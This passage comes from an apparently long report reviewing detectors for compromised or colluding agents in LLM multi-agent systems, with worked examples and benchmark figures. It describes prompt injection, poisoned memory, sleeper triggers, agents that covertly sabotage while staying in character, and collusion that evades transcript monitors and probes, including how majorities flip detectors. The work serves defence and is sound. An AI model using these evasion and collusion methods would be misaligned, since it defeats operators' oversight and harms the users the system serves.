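The best results came with α between 0.3 and 0.5. Another loss term penalises the compressed version for keeping detail that does not help predict the outcome. After each round, GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest anomaly score, then continues training on the conversation without it. In one four-agent case, it removed an attacker and then an agent that had hallucinated, and the remaining two agreed on the right answer.

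GUARDIAN trains on the conversation itself, so it can adapt to each new discussion. But an attacker that escapes the first few removals stays in the data the detector uses to learn what is normal. Any baseline built from past behaviour has this weakness.

Zhou and colleagues mostly used four agents without assigned roles, one of which was attacked in the first round. They also tested tampering with messages in transit and hallucinations that spread without an attacker. Each test used 100 questions and was repeated three times. When GPT-4o agents answered mathematics questions under attack, accuracy was 45.2% in a plain debate and 72.1% with GUARDIAN. DyLAN, which selects useful team members as it goes and was not designed as a security measure, reached 70.3%. That 1.8-point difference could easily be chance with so few questions. The gap was larger with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, where accuracy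 was 43.6% with DyLAN and 52.2% with GUARDIAN.

It's also unclear how much the conversation history helps. On mathematics questions with hallucinating GPT-3.5 Turbo agents, the full system scored 56.2% with four agents, compared with 49.3% for a version that used only the current round. With seven agents, the full system scored 45.5%, compared with 53.2% for the current-round version. The full system's score fell by more than 10 points between four agents and seven, although Zhou and colleagues describe performance as consistent across group sizes.

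They also report detection rates of 67% to 95%, which measure how often the agent removed in a round was anomalous, with more weight on early rounds. This is closer to precision than to recall, so it gives little idea of how many anomalous agents remained.

### Distance from a shared theme

What counts as normal in a conversation depends on its subject. A message about drug doses would be routine among medical agents but odd among agents booking travel. XG-Guard, the detector presented in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), therefore works out a theme for each conversation and measures how far each agent is from it.

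XG-Guard embeds each agent's whole response and also each of its tokens, because a harmful instruction may take up only a few words of a long and otherwise helpful message. It mixes in the neighbours' vectors but then adds the agent's own vector back, which reduces the blurring seen in the five-agent example. If hᵢ is the resulting vector for agent i, and there are N agents, the theme and the score are:

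theme = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

scoreᵢ = distance(hᵢ, theme)

The token score works the same way, using a theme made from tokens and averaging the distances of all the tokens in the agent's response. XG-Guard puts both scores on a common scale and combines them:

final score = sentence score + c × token score

Here c is the covariance between the two sets of scores, which is positive if they tend to rank the agents in the same order. With a sentence score of 1.8, a token score of 1.5 and c = 0.6, the final score is 2.7. If the two levels disagree and c is −0.6, the final score is 0.9. This correction matters because a few striking words can pull the token theme towards the attackers. In one test of tool attacks on a tree network, the AUROC was 0.996 with the correction, 0.91 without token scores and 0.48 with a plain average of the two levels.

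XG-Guard needs only normal conversations for training. It learns to move each agent's vector toward the theme of its own conversation and away from the theme of another conversation chosen at random. The token scores also show an operator which words contributed to a flag. In one case they highlighted "find the personal details", but punctuation marks sometimes scored highly too.

Pan and colleagues compared several detectors on the same tests, and the table gives each detector's AUROC averaged over the four network shapes. BlindGuard is an earlier detector that also trains only on normal conversations, and DOMINANT is a general-purpose method based on rebuilding nodes and links.

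| Attack and test set | G-Safeguard (labelled attacks) | XG-Guard | BlindGuard | DOMINANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common sense (CSQA) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Prompt injection, mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Tool attack (InjecAgent) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| False memory (PoisonRAG) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
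| False memory, common sense (CSQA) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

XG-Guard came close to the detector trained on labelled attacks, with the largest gap on common-sense questions. DOMINANT's score of 0.30 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so attackers were usually easier to reconstruct than honest agents. Perhaps attackers were easy to predict from one another because several repeated the same false claim. This result is stronger evidence against plain reconstruction than against GUARDIAN, which also uses the conversation's history and was not in the comparison.

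The reduction in harm that Pan and colleagues report is harder to interpret because XG-Guard always isolated the three agents with the highest scores. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with two of the same authors, gives the usual setting for these studies as eight agents and three attackers. Setting a detector to the number of attackers in advance gives it a considerable advantage. In a conversation with no attacker, the same rule would isolate three harmless agents every time. AUROC avoids this problem, but an operator would still have to find a threshold.

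### New networks and subtler attacks

Graph neural networks transfer well between network shapes because they apply the same learned mixing rule to every node, regardless of how many neighbours it has. Wang and colleagues trained on random graphs with 20% to 100% of the possible links, then tested on chains, trees and stars as well. Pan and colleagues found that average AUROC across the four shapes stayed between 0.95 and 0.96 for XG-Guard and between 0.98 and 0.99 for G-Safeguard.

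However, all of these networks had fixed links and orderly rounds. Many real systems have a coordinating agent that decides during the task which agent to consult next, and agents may finish their work at different times. Wang and colleagues expect their detector to handle changing networks, but they infer this from its results on fixed ones.

A detector that trains without labelled attacks may still need them for choosing its training settings. XG-Guard trains without them, but Pan and colleagues used different training settings for different test sets. An operator with no examples of attacks would have no obvious way to choose among such settings.

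The attacks were often conspicuous. In their mathematics test, Wang and colleagues instructed the attacker to reject the other agents' answers even when they were correct. A text embedding contains little evidence of an attack when the attacker's messages look ordinary. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, criticise graph-based defences for assuming openly malicious messages and synchronised rounds. Their detector uses the models' internal activations, and they report an F1 score 0.22 higher than graph-based methods on stealthy attacks, even with synchronised rounds.

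### When the majority is wrong

Detectors that compare agents with the group rely on most of the group being sound. In the five-agent example, suppose the research agent and the reviewer have also been persuaded, so that three agents now have the vector (0.1, 0.9). The theme moves from (0.74, 0.26) to (0.42, 0.58). The three misled agents are now 0.45 from the theme, the budget agent is 0.54 away, and the honest planner is farthest away at 0.82. A system that isolates the highest-scoring agent would therefore remove the planner, the agent most likely to correct the plan.

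The classifier trained on labelled attacks does better here. It gives the three misled agents a probability of 0.95, the budget agent 0.59 and the planner 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, it would wrongly flag the budget agent, whose vector reflects much of the others' enthusiasm for the suite, but it still ranks the misled agents highest. Its advantage depends on having been trained on this kind of attack, so it could miss all three misled agents if the attack were new.

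The same problem can arise without any attack. If most agents share a mistake, the messages of an agent that corrects it will be far from the theme and hard to predict from what the others write. These scores measure disagreement, so someone still has to check who is right before removing an agent. The problem is worse if attackers coordinate.

### Tools, messages and whole paths

Comparing messages with a group average also ignores differences in agents' permissions. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph that includes tools as well as agents, and uses a language model to judge what happens on it. It is separate from the Sentinel Agents of Gosmar and Dahl.

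Before the system runs, SentinelAgent draws a graph of the permitted interactions, including which agents may call which tools. During the run it draws a second graph of what the agents actually do. It then looks for problems at three levels:

- A node check asks whether an agent or tool is behaving as it should. The research agent would fail if it called a payment tool outside its permissions.
- An edge check examines a message or tool call. It could flag a message from the research agent that changes the customer's budget without authority, even if nothing else about that agent is unusual.
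- A path check follows a chain of steps. A web page may lead to a summary, then to a new plan and finally to a payment, with each step looking reasonable on its own.

Path checks matter most for failures that no single agent causes, such as the leak to the burglar, which scoring each agent separately could miss. He et al. tried the system on an email assistant and Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system from Microsoft. They report that it detected unauthorised tool use, manipulated prompts and collusion. Case studies like these can show that the approach is workable, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

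The design also assumes that nobody has compromised SentinelAgent or the infrastructure it runs on. That is a strong assumption, because attackers may be able to influence SentinelAgent, like any language-model judge, through what it reads. A small graph neural network cannot follow instructions hidden in a message, although an attacker may still find wording that gives it a low score.

### Cutting a link or lowering trust

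Cutting a flagged agent's links is simple and quick, but a false alarm can be disruptive. In a star network, for example, isolating the central agent stops all communication between the agents. A less drastic response is to let the other agents keep reading the flagged agent's messages but give those messages less weight.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model, a model of opinion dynamics from sociology, helps to show what this can achieve. Each agent has an opinion x, which here runs from 0 (against the suite) to 1 (for it). In every round, the agent combines its original opinion with the current opinions of the agents it trusts:

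new xᵢ = sᵢ × original xᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × (sum over all agents j of wᵢⱼ × current xⱼ)

The number sᵢ is agent i's stubbornness, and wᵢⱼ is its trust in agent j. Each agent's trust weights, including its trust in itself, add up to 1.

Suppose the vendor is completely stubborn and stays at 1, while the other four start at 0 and have no stubbornness. If each gives the vendor a weight of 0.2, their opinion after t rounds is 1 − 0.8^t, which is 0.49 after three rounds and 0.89 after ten. Reducing the weight to 0.05 lowers these figures to 0.14 and 0.40, but in both cases the opinion approaches 1. Even a little trust in an agent that never changes its opinion will therefore bring the others close to that opinion if the conversation goes on long enough.

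The outcome changes if the honest agents also hold on to their original opinions. With a stubbornness of 0.5, they settle at 0.17 when their trust in the vendor is 0.2, and at 0.05 when it is 0.05. But stubborn agents are slower to accept good corrections, and those corrections are much of the reason for having several agents. Lowering trust in one suspect does less damage than making every agent stubborn, so long as the detector has picked the right suspect.

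Language-model agents exchange text, so an operator would have to apply these weights indirectly, perhaps by telling each agent how reliable a sender has been. The agents may not follow this advice consistently. Lower trust also provides little protection against a message that causes immediate harm, such as an instruction to send a password.

### Checking a message before delivery

G-Safeguard acts only after a round has finished, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents will already have been compromised by then. SAIGuard, built by Shi and colleagues, checks messages before the recipients act on them. It turns each agent's role, memory, tools and history into a vector and attaches the new message to the recipient's vector. A two-layer graph neural network then simulates how the message would affect the agents over roughly two rounds, without running their language models.

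A decoder trained on normal conversations then reconstructs the simulated state of each agent and of the whole system. If any reconstruction error is above its threshold, SAIGuard intervenes. It blocks malicious messages from outside. If someone has tampered with a message between two agents, it deletes the message and prompts the sender to write it again, without removing the sender from the conversation.

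SAIGuard sets its thresholds from the errors in normal conversations:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the errors from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable with a standard deviation when the errors follow a normal curve. If the errors are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12, the median is 2 and the MAD is 1, so the threshold is about 6.4. The mean plus three standard deviations would be about 16, because the error of 12 raises both. A few strange conversations in the training data therefore change the median-based threshold much less.

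Shi and colleagues justify the simulation with a test on six agents, in which a tool attack changed each agent's state by at most 3% but changed the combined state by 52%. If the combined state were a simple average, a gap this large would require the agents' vectors to almost cancel out, so its size may depend heavily on how the states were combined.

The main comparison used GPT-4o mini, with eight agents and three attacks in each system. These figures are percentages averaged over the four network shapes. The first four columns show the attack success rate, and the last shows average accuracy on the agents' tasks.

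| Defence | Prompt injection | Tool attack | Poisoned memory | Hijacked messages | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 54.1 | 51.2 | 14.0 | 63.8 |
| BlindGuard | 12.5 | 28.1 | 39.8 | 0.8 | 76.1 |
| G-Safeguard | 9.4 | 18.1 | 39.7 | 2.3 | 79.5 |
| XG-Guard | 9.1 | 17.5 | 39.0 | 0.5 | 80.1 |
| SAIGuard | 8.5 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 89.8 |

SAIGuard was barely better than XG-Guard against prompt injection but far better against poisoned memory. Some of its advantage may come from how it responds to attacks. When SAIGuard detects an attack on an agent, it replaces the malicious prompt with a harmless one, whereas the other defences isolate the agent after it has written something. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of acting early from the benefit of repairing the agent.

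The simulation seems to contribute fairly little to detection. On the poisoned-memory test, SAIGuard's F1 score was 98.7% with the simulation and 96.0% without it. A simpler filter that checked messages before delivery, without modeling how they spread, might therefore provide much of the protection.

The results for poisoned memory also depend heavily on the test. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, XG-Guard cut the share of misbehaving agents from about 22% to 4%, or by roughly four-fifths. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, it cut the attack success rate by only about a quarter. Both used questions from PoisonRAG, but Pan and colleagues counted individual agents, while Shi and colleagues checked the output for the attacker's false answer. An operator choosing a defence would learn more from testing it on the system it is meant to protect than from either figure.

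## Can detectors find agents that hide their aims or work together?

Comparing agents with one another works badly when a harmful agent's messages all look ordinary, or when many agents misbehave together, as hundreds did in the breach of July 2026.

### One deviant and six

In the earlier five-agent example, three misled agents were enough to make the honest planner look like the outlier. A simpler case with ten agents shows how the result depends on the number of compromised agents. Honest agents never promote the expensive suite and have a value of 0, while compromised agents always promote it and have a value of 1. The detector scores each agent by its distance from the group average.

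| Compromised agents | Group average | Distance of each compromised agent | Distance of each honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the detector flags distances above 0.5, it flags only the compromised agent when there is just one. With six compromised agents, it flags all four honest agents and clears the six compromised ones. In general, if a share f of the agents is compromised, each compromised agent's distance is 1 − f and each honest agent's is f, so the ranking reverses once more than half are compromised.

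A detector that measures distance in standard deviations fails with far fewer compromised agents. The standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), so each compromised agent scores √((1 − f)/f). One compromised agent in ten scores 3, which just meets the usual threshold. Two in ten score only 2 each, so the detector misses both. Using the median instead of the average helps while compromised agents are in the minority, because the median stays at 0. With six compromised agents in ten, the median becomes 1, and the four honest agents get the largest possible deviation.

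A guarantee that holds "as long as most agents are honest" also assumes the set of agents is fixed. Yang and colleagues point out that in open systems, where agents can join or create new agents, the share of malicious agents can change during a run. They add that agreement among agents is weaker evidence when they covertly coordinate, just as it is when they share errors.

### Agents that stay in character

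Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, studied malicious agents that keep to their roles and sound cooperative. They modelled four kinds of behaviour:

- In suboptimal fixation, the agent keeps arguing for a defensible but worse answer, such as code with so much error handling that nobody can maintain it.
- In reframing misalignment, it gradually moves the group from the user's question to a different one.
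- In fake injection, it presents invented facts as common knowledge, for example by recommending a software library that doesn't exist.
- In execution delay, it raises needless concerns, so the group still gets the right answer but at a higher cost.

They placed one such agent in teams built on GPT-4o mini. When the agents worked as equals, success on a programming test fell from 84% to 55% with fake injection and to 51% with reframing. Execution delay hardly affected accuracy on general-knowledge questions but increased token use by 68%. Larger teams didn't reduce the harm. In a separate programming test with reframing, accuracy fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six.

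The detector AgentXposed uses HEXACO, a personality model from psychology with six traits, including honesty–humility. A language model scores each agent from 1 to 10 on every trait, based on its role and early messages, and updates the scores as the conversation goes on. Suppose an agent's scores change from (8, 5, 6, 7, 7, 5) to (5, 5, 6, 6, 4, 5). The average change is (3 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 + 0) / 6 = 1.17, which is above the threshold of 1, so AgentXposed starts to question the agent. Each question depends on the previous answers, an approach adapted from the Reid technique, a police interrogation method. The answers change the scores again, and AgentXposed identifies malicious agents by the size of the total change.

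The table gives precision, then recall, for the agent structures with the best and worst results.

| Behaviour | Agents in a hierarchy | Agents as equals |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal fixation | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 |
| Fake injection | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.78 / 0.68 |
| Reframing misalignment | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.78 / 0.66 |
| Execution delay | 0.78 / 0.64 | 0.76 / 0.56 |

AgentXposed missed between 22% and 44% of the hidden agents. It did much better on two undisguised attacks, with F1 scores above 0.89 when a coordinator ran the team. All of these tests used logs from multiple-choice questions, which probably made suboptimal fixation easier to find because each question had one clearly right answer. Xie and colleagues describe testing only on conversations that contained an attack, so the precision figures are a poor guide to a system in which most conversations are clean.

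It's not obvious that a human personality model describes anything stable in a language model. HEXACO gave higher F1 scores than two other personality models, Myers–Briggs and the Big Five. But the recall figures are all multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests that each test had 80 malicious agents. If so, HEXACO caught between zero and ten more of them than Myers–Briggs did.

A more basic difficulty is that the initial profile depends partly on the agent's own early messages, so an agent that is malicious from its first message may not change much afterwards. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, sleeper agents that seem harmless until a trigger appears, like the dormant backdoors mentioned earlier. By then the other agents may already rely on them. Questioning could help if it provokes the hidden behaviour early. In *The Adaptive Interrogator* (2026), a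 judge agent develops questions meant to expose models with hidden triggers. Detection reached 100% in some configurations, but this best case doesn't show how well the method would work on an unfamiliar model.

### Reading activations instead of messages

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Xu and colleagues built AcMAS, a detector that uses these numbers instead of the agents' messages, which may look harmless. In one of their examples, an attacker plants in an agent's memory the claim that J. R. R. Tolkien was born in England. He was born in what is now South Africa, but the claim contains nothing that a filter for malicious language would recognise.

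Unlike graph detectors, AcMAS also doesn't depend on agents exchanging messages in orderly rounds. When messages arrive late or at irregular intervals, the graph may look very different from the ones a graph detector was trained on.

AcMAS takes the activations from the model's final layer at the last token of each response. It rescales this vector, h, to length 1 and compares it with a prototype, μ, the average of about 100 rescaled vectors from normal runs:

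divergence = 1 − (h / ‖h‖) · μ

The dot product is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. A value of 0.95 gives a divergence of 0.05, which is below the usual threshold of 0.12, while a value of 0.80 gives 0.20 and a flag. AcMAS then tries to repair the flagged agent by moving its activations towards the prototype and having the model write the response again. The size of the move depends on the divergence:

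strength = (divergence − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12)

A divergence of 0.20 gives a strength of 0.35, so the activations move about a third of the way. At a divergence of 0.35 or above, they move all the way.

Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on disguised prompt injections, manipulated tool outputs and poisoned memories. Its F1 score was between 0.92 and 0.95 on every test set, with or without synchronised rounds, and its false-positive rate was between 0.04 and 0.07. G-Safeguard, the graph detector trained on labelled attacks, had an average F1 of about 0.71 with synchronised rounds and 0.43 without them. Xu and colleagues report that AcMAS leads by 0.55 without synchronised rounds, but this seems to be its lead over the average of G-Safeguard and the weaker BlindGuard. Its lead over G-Safeguard alone was about 0.50. Detection added only about 0.2% to the model's running time.

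The repair results are more surprising, because moving activations towards an average shouldn't supply a specific missing fact. On questions that needed facts from several agents, the system gave exactly the right answer 62.1% of the time without an attack. Under attack, it did so 61.9% of the time with AcMAS and 35.5% with G-Safeguard, which isolates flagged agents. Perhaps the model already knew where Tolkien was born and only needed to disregard the planted claim. If so, the repair would help less with facts the model has never encountered, such as tonight's room prices.

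AcMAS is still partly vulnerable to large numbers of attackers. When agents work in synchronised rounds, it updates its prototype of normal behaviour after each round, using the agents it judged normal. This raised F1 from 0.87 to 0.95 in one test, but it also lets undetected attackers influence the prototype. Performance held up until half the agents were compromised, then declined.

The prototype also depends heavily on the task. When Xu and colleagues built it from common-sense questions and applied it to agents using tools, AcMAS flagged every normal agent. They had to add 300 normal runs from the new task to lower the false-positive rate to 0.07. A new prototype needs only 50 to 100 runs, so an operator would do better to build one than to adapt the old one.

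### Comparing activations across a group

To detect collusion, a monitor has to combine evidence from several agents without knowing which of them are involved. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to separate colluding agents from honest ones in simulated committee discussions. The discussions are part of NARCBench, a set of collusion tests the team created, and the main setting had two colluders among four agents.

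The probe gives each agent a suspicion score, and there are several ways to combine the scores. Suppose they are 2.9, 2.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Peak Suspicion uses the highest score, 2.9. Deception Split uses the gap between the top two and the bottom two, which is 2.8 − 0.2 = 2.6 if it compares averages. This suits a pair of colluders but assumes the number of colluders in advance. Without that assumption, any group of two or more agents could be colluding, which gives 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups for n agents, or 1,013 for ten. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group size and strength of signal, and no method performed best on all of their tasks.

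Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, adapted a method from the search for disease clusters and other unusual subsets. For a group of k suspects among n agents, they compute:

S = (suspects' average − average of the rest) / √(1/k + 1/(n − k))

The detector picks the group with the highest S. For any group size, the agents with the highest probe scores give the highest S, so with ten agents the detector only has to check nine groups. Suppose the probe gives six colluders a score of 1 and four honest agents a score of 0. S is 1.55 for the correct six, 1.26 for five of them, and 1.24 for the six plus one honest agent. A colluding majority no longer misleads the detector, because researchers fixed the meaning of a high score when they trained the probe. The method needs a working probe and at least one honest agent for comparison.

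### How well do the probes carry over?

Rose and colleagues tested their probes on new tasks without retraining them. In one, two blackjack players secretly agreed on a code, and one of them used ordinary table talk to tell the other which cards remained. The best method of combining the probes' scores had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four open models, but an operator would have to choose a method before knowing which one works best. Language models that read the transcripts couldn't separate these games from honest ones without examples of the code. Even with examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

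Results on less specialised tasks were weaker. An early version of the study, which used one model, included sabotaged code reviews, slanted news and stock manipulation. The best AUROC on these tasks was 0.84, compared with 1.00 on the committees. Rose and colleagues also tried environments built by other researchers, where agents colluded without being told to. In one of these, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so a transcript monitor would have had little to find. The probes transferred only partially to these environments, which suggests that they had learned something specific to agents acting on instructions.

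### An instruction is not a decision

Mohsin and Rahman investigated what the probes had learned. In the NARCBench committees, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction. They ran 2,500 new discussions of the NARCBench scenarios, with three to eight agents in each. Some of the agents they added received the same instruction but refused, and their prompts included a sentence saying that they had declined. Others coordinated privately for honest reasons.

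They also tested detectors before the committee voted. NARCBench scores a committee after its vote, when the outcome may reveal the colluders. A rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it can't be used before the vote. The AUROC of language-model judges fell from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it. The following results are from before the vote, with thresholds set to flag 1% of the committees without collusion.

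| Detector | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original NARCBench probe | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Text classifier (ModernBERT) | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Language-model judge (Mistral Small) | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 0.45 | 0.91 |

A new probe trained by the original method did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's version of AcMAS flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary agents. Xu and colleagues designed AcMAS for other attacks, and Mohsin and Rahman had to rebuild it because its code isn't public. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that unusual activations reveal an agent's intentions.

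The probe with a recall of 0.86 also relied mostly on the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and private messages from the agents' context and scored the same public messages again, the probe's AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell to between 0.75 and 0.80 in a code-review task and on two other models. Removing text gives the probe unfamiliar input, which could explain some of the drop. But the probe also flagged 59% of cases in which colluders received the instruction and then neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, compared with 90% of cases in which they acted on it.

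Detecting a secret instruction is still useful, because an operator would want to know that someone had told an agent to collude, even if the agent refused. But removing every flagged agent would also remove the ones that refused, and this kind of detection helps less when collusion develops without instructions.

Mohsin and Rahman looked for evidence of the decision itself by giving agents identical prompts and letting them choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction had been removed. The activations therefore contain some information about the decision, but at a false-positive rate of 1% this probe missed more than half of the collusion attempts. In another test, the researchers trained the collusive goal into the model instead of putting it in the prompts. Their probes identified these agents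 with an AUROC of 0.995, but may have partly detected traces of the extra training.

Reading the conversation more carefully wouldn't have closed the gap, because in 57% of the committee attempts no colluder argued publicly for the target before the vote. Even a detector that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at the same false-positive rate.

### Access to the model and realistic examples

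Activation methods need access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial models rarely give their customers. In the travel system, the operator could monitor a planner running on its own copy of an open model, but probably not a vendor agent run by another company, which is the agent it has least reason to trust. Xu and colleagues reply that organisations often keep their most sensitive tasks on local models, where activations are available, but this protects only part of a mixed system. Activations from different models also aren't directly comparable, so AcMAS needs a separate prototype for each model. Xu and colleagues tested it only on systems where every agent used the same model.

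Detectors also need training examples. Researchers can stage thousands of conversations in which they know who is colluding, but the staging can introduce clues that real cases lack. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, a classifier that used only message length, message count, speaking position and group size separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was only 0.54, close to chance, so an operator should ask what kinds of honest agent a detector was tested on.

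Detectors also tend to do worse against agents that have adapted to them. Rose and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which colluders knew about the monitoring. The probes still ranked most colluders above honest agents, but recall at a fixed threshold could drop sharply. Operators can't rule out such a drop from a high AUROC, because they have to set the threshold before knowing how the agents will behave.

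## Why screen everything quickly and examine only a few cases closely?

Even a detector with a well-chosen threshold produces mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a month and misbehave in ten of them. A fast detector flags 95% of the sessions with misbehaviour and 1% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 9.5 of the ten and about 1,000 harmless sessions, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

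An operator can run a quick, broad screen on every session and treat the sessions it flags as candidates. Only those candidates then get a slower, more specific examination. Content moderators divide their work in a similar way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 paper on low-compute detectors for Google's language models, traces this two-stage design to a 2001 method for finding objects in images. In that method, a fast first layer rejected most of the picture, and the heavier computation ran only on the ambiguous parts.

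### Rare events and false alarms

Bayes' rule gives the precision of a detector from its recall r, its false-positive rate f and the base rate b:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

In the example, this is 0.0001 × 0.95 / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01), or 0.94%. The same rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × r / f

The odds start at 1 to 9,999. The ratio r/f, called the likelihood ratio, is 95, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 105. For a flag to be more likely right than wrong, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 9,999. With a recall of 95%, the detector could raise no more than about one false alarm in 10,500 harmless sessions.

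Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to a small network with a couple of dozen users. He assumed that its computers wrote 1,000,000 log records a day, and that two daily intrusions affected ten records each, so 20 records in a million belonged to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its recall to 70% would only reduce that share to 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect recall.

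If ten records count as one event, that last detector would raise about 100 false alarms a day. A security officer might have time to check them all, but Axelsson expected the officer to stop taking them seriously. Nobody had yet run experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who supervise power stations and factories, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. He also cited security lore from 1948 that advises intruders to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

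False alarms are much less of a problem if misbehaviour is common. If 20% of the sessions contained a mistake, 96% of the fast detector's flags would be correct. But it would also flag about a fifth of all sessions, so examining only those closely would save much less. Two tiers therefore suit rare events such as attacks better than everyday errors, which affected at least 24% of final reasoning steps in the escape-room tests of Ma and colleagues.

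### Adding the examination

Suppose the examination flags 90% of the misbehaving sessions that reach it and 2% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 8.6 of the 9.5 misbehaving sessions and 20 of the 1,000 harmless ones. About 30% of the remaining flags are correct, and a person could plausibly read 29 sessions a month. The examination has a likelihood ratio of 45 (90% / 2%), which multiplied by the screen's 95 gives a combined ratio of 4,275.

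If one examination costs as much as 1,000 screenings, the screen costs 100,000 units and the examinations about 1,009,000. Examining every session would cost 100 million, so the two tiers together cost about 1.1% as much. In general, adding a screen saves money if

share of cases the screen settles > cost of one screening / cost of one examination

The screen in the example settles 99% of cases and needs to settle only 0.1% to save money. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) applies the same break-even test to systems that try a cheap language model before an expensive one, and warns that a cascade can become a net loss if the share settled early falls over time. For agents, a software update that made ordinary sessions look unusual could lower that share. If the screen began to flag 20% of sessions, it would still save money, but the total bill would be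 about 18 times as high.

Screening first would be useful even if examinations took no time or compute. Examining all 100,000 sessions with the same error rates would correctly flag 9 misbehaving sessions but also raise 2,000 false alarms. Screening first removes 99% of those false alarms and misses, on average, less than half of one misbehaving session.

That comparison makes examining everything look slightly worse than it is. The harmless sessions that the screen flags are the odd-looking ones, such as the family visiting six cities. An examination that wrongly flags 2% of those would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary sessions, so an operator who tests an examination on ordinary sessions will underestimate its false-alarm rate on the sessions that the screen flags.

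### What the screen misses

The examination never receives a session that the screen has passed, so

recall of both tiers = recall of the screen × recall of the examination on flagged cases

The close examination only sees cases that the screen flags, so if the screen catches 60% of attacks, the two stages together will catch at most 60%. The loss is worst for misbehaviour that the screen can't measure. If the agents in the July 2026 breach really did look harmless individually, a screen that scores one agent at a time would have flagged little for closer examination.

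The usual remedy is to lower the screen's threshold and use the close examination to filter out the extra false alarms, but some will still get through. Suppose a lower threshold raises the screen's recall to 99% and its false-positive rate to 5%. The two tiers then catch 8.9 misbehaving sessions instead of 8.6, but they leave 100 false alarms instead of 20 and take 5.1% of the work of examining everything instead of 1.1%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm one misbehaving session can do.

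It is also hard to find out what the screen misses. In the example, it passes about 99,000 sessions, which include on average 0.5 misbehaving ones. Examining 1,000 of them at random would nearly double the examination work and have about a 0.5% chance of finding a missed case. An operator would learn more by staging attacks and counting how many the screen flags, although staged attacks may be easier to detect than real ones.

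### When both tiers make the same mistakes

Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the two detectors err independently. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of language models in penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), points out that this assumption often fails when both detectors come from the same family of models and differ only in their prompts. It represents the overlap with a number ρ, which is 0 if the second detector judges independently and 1 if it repeats the first one's verdict. The table applies ρ to the example as the share of flagged sessions on which the examination repeats the screen's verdict.

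| ρ | Misbehaving sessions left | False alarms left | Precision | Likelihood ratio of the examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 | 20 | 30% | 45 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 118 | 6.8% | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 510 | 1.7% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 |

Even if the examination repeats the screen's verdict in only one case in ten, false alarms rise nearly sixfold. *Agentic Security* therefore recommends a second detector that differs from the first in an important way, for example by using a model from another provider, another kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model cannot fake. In the travel system, if a language model suspects the vendor agent of overcharging, a simple check could then compare the charge with the hotel's published price.

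### "Both" and "either"

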